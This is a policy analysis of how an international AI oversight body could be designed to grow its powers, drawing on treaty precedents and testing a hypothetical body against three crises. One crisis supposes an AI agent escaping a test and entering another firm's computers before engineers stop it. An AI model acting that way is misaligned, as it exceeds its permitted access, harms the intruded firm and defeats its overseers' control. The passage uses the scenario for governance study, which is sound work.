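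Growth clauses can help a body learn more, but they can't make a great power act on what it finds or stay a member. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, looked at what happens after inspectors find a violation. He values the technical information that the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons provide, but neither can impose serious penalties itself. The chemical weapons body can launch a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice, a far stronger power than any AI body is likely to get soon. Yet when it found Syria in violation and suspended the country's privileges in 2021, Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger action in the Security Council. The United States also left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

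More recent proposals are narrower, to make agreement easier. Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* recommends one very basic goal and leaves out anything that divides governments over values. ICT4Peace (2026) would make rules binding only for extreme cross-border risks (loss of control and biological, cyber or military misuse), and only for systems above a threshold of computing power and capability. States would cooperate voluntarily on evaluation methods and a common format for incident reports, and keep full discretion over everything else. The proposal is modeled on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed shared standards only for banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system.

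ICT4Peace proposes a narrow subject with binding core rules, while Chesterman and Hall propose a wider subject with weaker powers. If the founders want the body to grow, the wider subject is probably the better choice, because under the International Court of Justice's opinions an organization can claim new powers more easily than new tasks. A body whose charter covered only loss of control and misuse would struggle to take up a market crash caused by ordinary AI trading programs.

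Other designs build growth into a series of treaties. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a Canadian think tank's proposal, starts with a general convention and adds protocols, which a core group of states could adopt first. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the lawyer Jianyun Huang proposes the same structure for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, so that obligations can increase as states come to agree. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to establish a China-backed organization of that name in Shanghai, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Two months earlier, OpenAI had backed an American-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

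#### Ready drafts and agreed triggers

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare treaties before a crisis and adopt them when one occurs. They cite an American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (a group of refrigerant gases) that was ready years before governments agreed the Kigali Amendment in 2016. They recommend fixing the scope and main obligations in advance, writing the rest as modules that governments can match to the crisis, and using existing means of enforcement where possible. The drafts would contain "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and crossing one, for instance by using AI to design a biological weapon, could activate a protocol for reporting threats.

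Agreed triggers would automatically activate emergency powers within each country. A government could then demand data quickly or temporarily restrict a system, subject to court review. Wilkinson and colleagues would also give national AI institutes a formal role in crises and let their international network host rapid-response teams.

These preparations are sensible, but an automatic trigger won't end all disagreement. Governments will argue about whether the event met the trigger instead of whether to act.

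### A small body in three crises

A hypothetical AI body has 60 members, including the United States and China. It can only collect incident reports and agree on shared testing methods. Its charter contains all seven clauses, and changes to its annexes take effect unless a third of the members object. The table shows how most of the clauses would work in three crises.

| Clause | Contained agent incident | Mass-casualty event with a clear cause | Disaster with a disputed cause |
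|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Applies if the definition covers incidents without harm | Applies immediately | Applies only if suspected AI involvement counts |
| Unofficial information | Can reveal an unreported incident | Adds little | Important and heavily contested |
| Emergency power | Should stay unused | Supports a recommendation to suspend the model | Looks like an accusation and may lapse |
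| Reserve fund | Pays for a short technical review | Pays for a response team | Pays for a joint investigation |
| Technical annexes | Could add this type of incident | Could add new tests | Could require better records |

In the first crisis, an American company's agent breaks out of a test and enters another firm's computers before engineers stop it. The United States could block the process at the first step, perhaps without intending to. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. They see the same problem with the planned US–China incident channel, because neither government currently receives the information it would need to send.

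If the victim published what had happened, the body could ask Washington to confirm it, and Washington could reply that the matter was domestic. The members could still add similar incidents to the annex, since blocking a change takes 20 objections, far more than the two leading states have. The body would gain a better definition and perhaps a new shared test. Compulsory audits would have to wait for the scheduled vote, and a minor incident might not change many votes.

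In the second case, criminals use a model to design a pathogen that kills thousands of people, and the developer's records show how they did it. The executive head recommends suspending the model within days, and the fund sends experts to countries that invite them. A protocol on compulsory testing, drafted in advance, could reach the members within weeks. The developer's home state could ignore the recommendation, keep the experts out and refuse to ratify the protocol. The state would face far more pressure than after the contained incident, and if its own citizens had died it might lead the effort, as the United States did after September 11. But it could also restrict the model under national law and see no need for a stronger international body.

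The third crisis is a power cut that spreads across several countries during a heatwave and kills hundreds. An AI system was helping to balance the grid, but a transformer had also failed, and one government suspects a cyberattack. The first test in Gomez and colleagues' framework is whether AI was a causal factor, and assessors record how confident they are in their answer. A body that required certainty at that stage would discard the case before investigating it.

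Wilkinson and colleagues consider a crisis with a disputed origin among the least likely to produce lasting rules. They recommend joint investigations and intelligence-sharing to establish the cause. In such a crisis, the leading states could do the most damage by withholding evidence. A developer's government might withhold the system's logs, while a rival government blamed the developer without disclosing its intelligence. An emergency recommendation would probably fail to win 40 votes. The best realistic result might be a public report that gave a level of confidence for each explanation, followed by a rule requiring operators to keep better records.

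### Governments that see the growth coming

The main objection to all these clauses is that governments can read them. A state that expects a modest body to become a powerful one may refuse to join, or join only after weakening the charter. Put simply, a government will join if

$$b > p \times c$$

where $b$ is what it expects to gain from the body, $p$ is the chance that the body will acquire powers it dislikes, and $c$ is what those powers would cost it. Good growth clauses raise $p$. The United States and China also have an unusually high $c$, because their companies would face most of the inspections, and a fairly low $b$, because each can regulate its own laboratories.

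Governments already reason this way, as the reservations of early IMO members and the American objections to the UN's scientific panel showed. A weakened charter could be worse than one with no provision for growth. If wary states insist on a sentence that forbids the body to examine models, later members can't do what the IMF's Board did with financial assessments and establish that power by interpretation. This favors leaving growth clauses out and letting the mandate expand through practice. But officials who widen a mandate without a clear decision tend to provoke suspicion, as the IAEA found with the state-level concept, whereas with open clauses governments at least know what they are accepting.

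There is also evidence that states may join an organization even when they can foresee its growth. The founding treaties of ICAO and the WHO explicitly allowed these organizations to make new rules, and almost every state joined. Both treaties also let governments refuse individual rules. However, governments were founding many organizations in the 1940s, and *International AI Institutions* observes that they now often prefer to adapt existing ones.

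An opt-out lowers $c$, since a member can reject a new duty without leaving. But it also reduces coverage, and the states with the most advanced laboratories have the strongest reasons to use it. It can also leave members with different obligations, as has happened at the World Trade Organization, where each member decides whether to accept an amendment. Côte d'Ivoire applied the amended agreement on intellectual property while neighbouring Ghana applied the old one, according to Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023). Differences in safety rules could do more harm than differences in patent rules, because they could encourage a developer to move to the laxer country.

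Expiry dates reassure a government that an unwelcome commitment will end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms as the closest precedent. The treaty had a 15-year limit and allowed for a five-year extension, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The Soviet Union collapsed before the 15 years were over, and the United States and Russia negotiated new treaties. But an agreement with an expiry date may lapse, and a state that expected to lead in AI by that date could demand concessions for renewing it.

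Separate protocols reassure wary states even more, but they are slower and can leave gaps like those left by the IAEA's Additional Protocol. The founders could instead begin without the states that object. But Ho and colleagues warn that such clubs, though quicker to decide, may find it harder to bring in other countries later. Two rival clubs, one around Washington and one around Shanghai, would make that even harder.

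These concessions do the least harm if the founders match each one to the right kind of clause. Opt-outs suit testing standards, expiry dates suit emergency measures, and separate protocols suit inspections, which the leading states wouldn't accept in advance. The duty to report incidents should have no opt-out, because every other clause depends on the information it provides. That would be the hardest term to get the United States to accept, since it would first have to pass a law requiring its companies to report.
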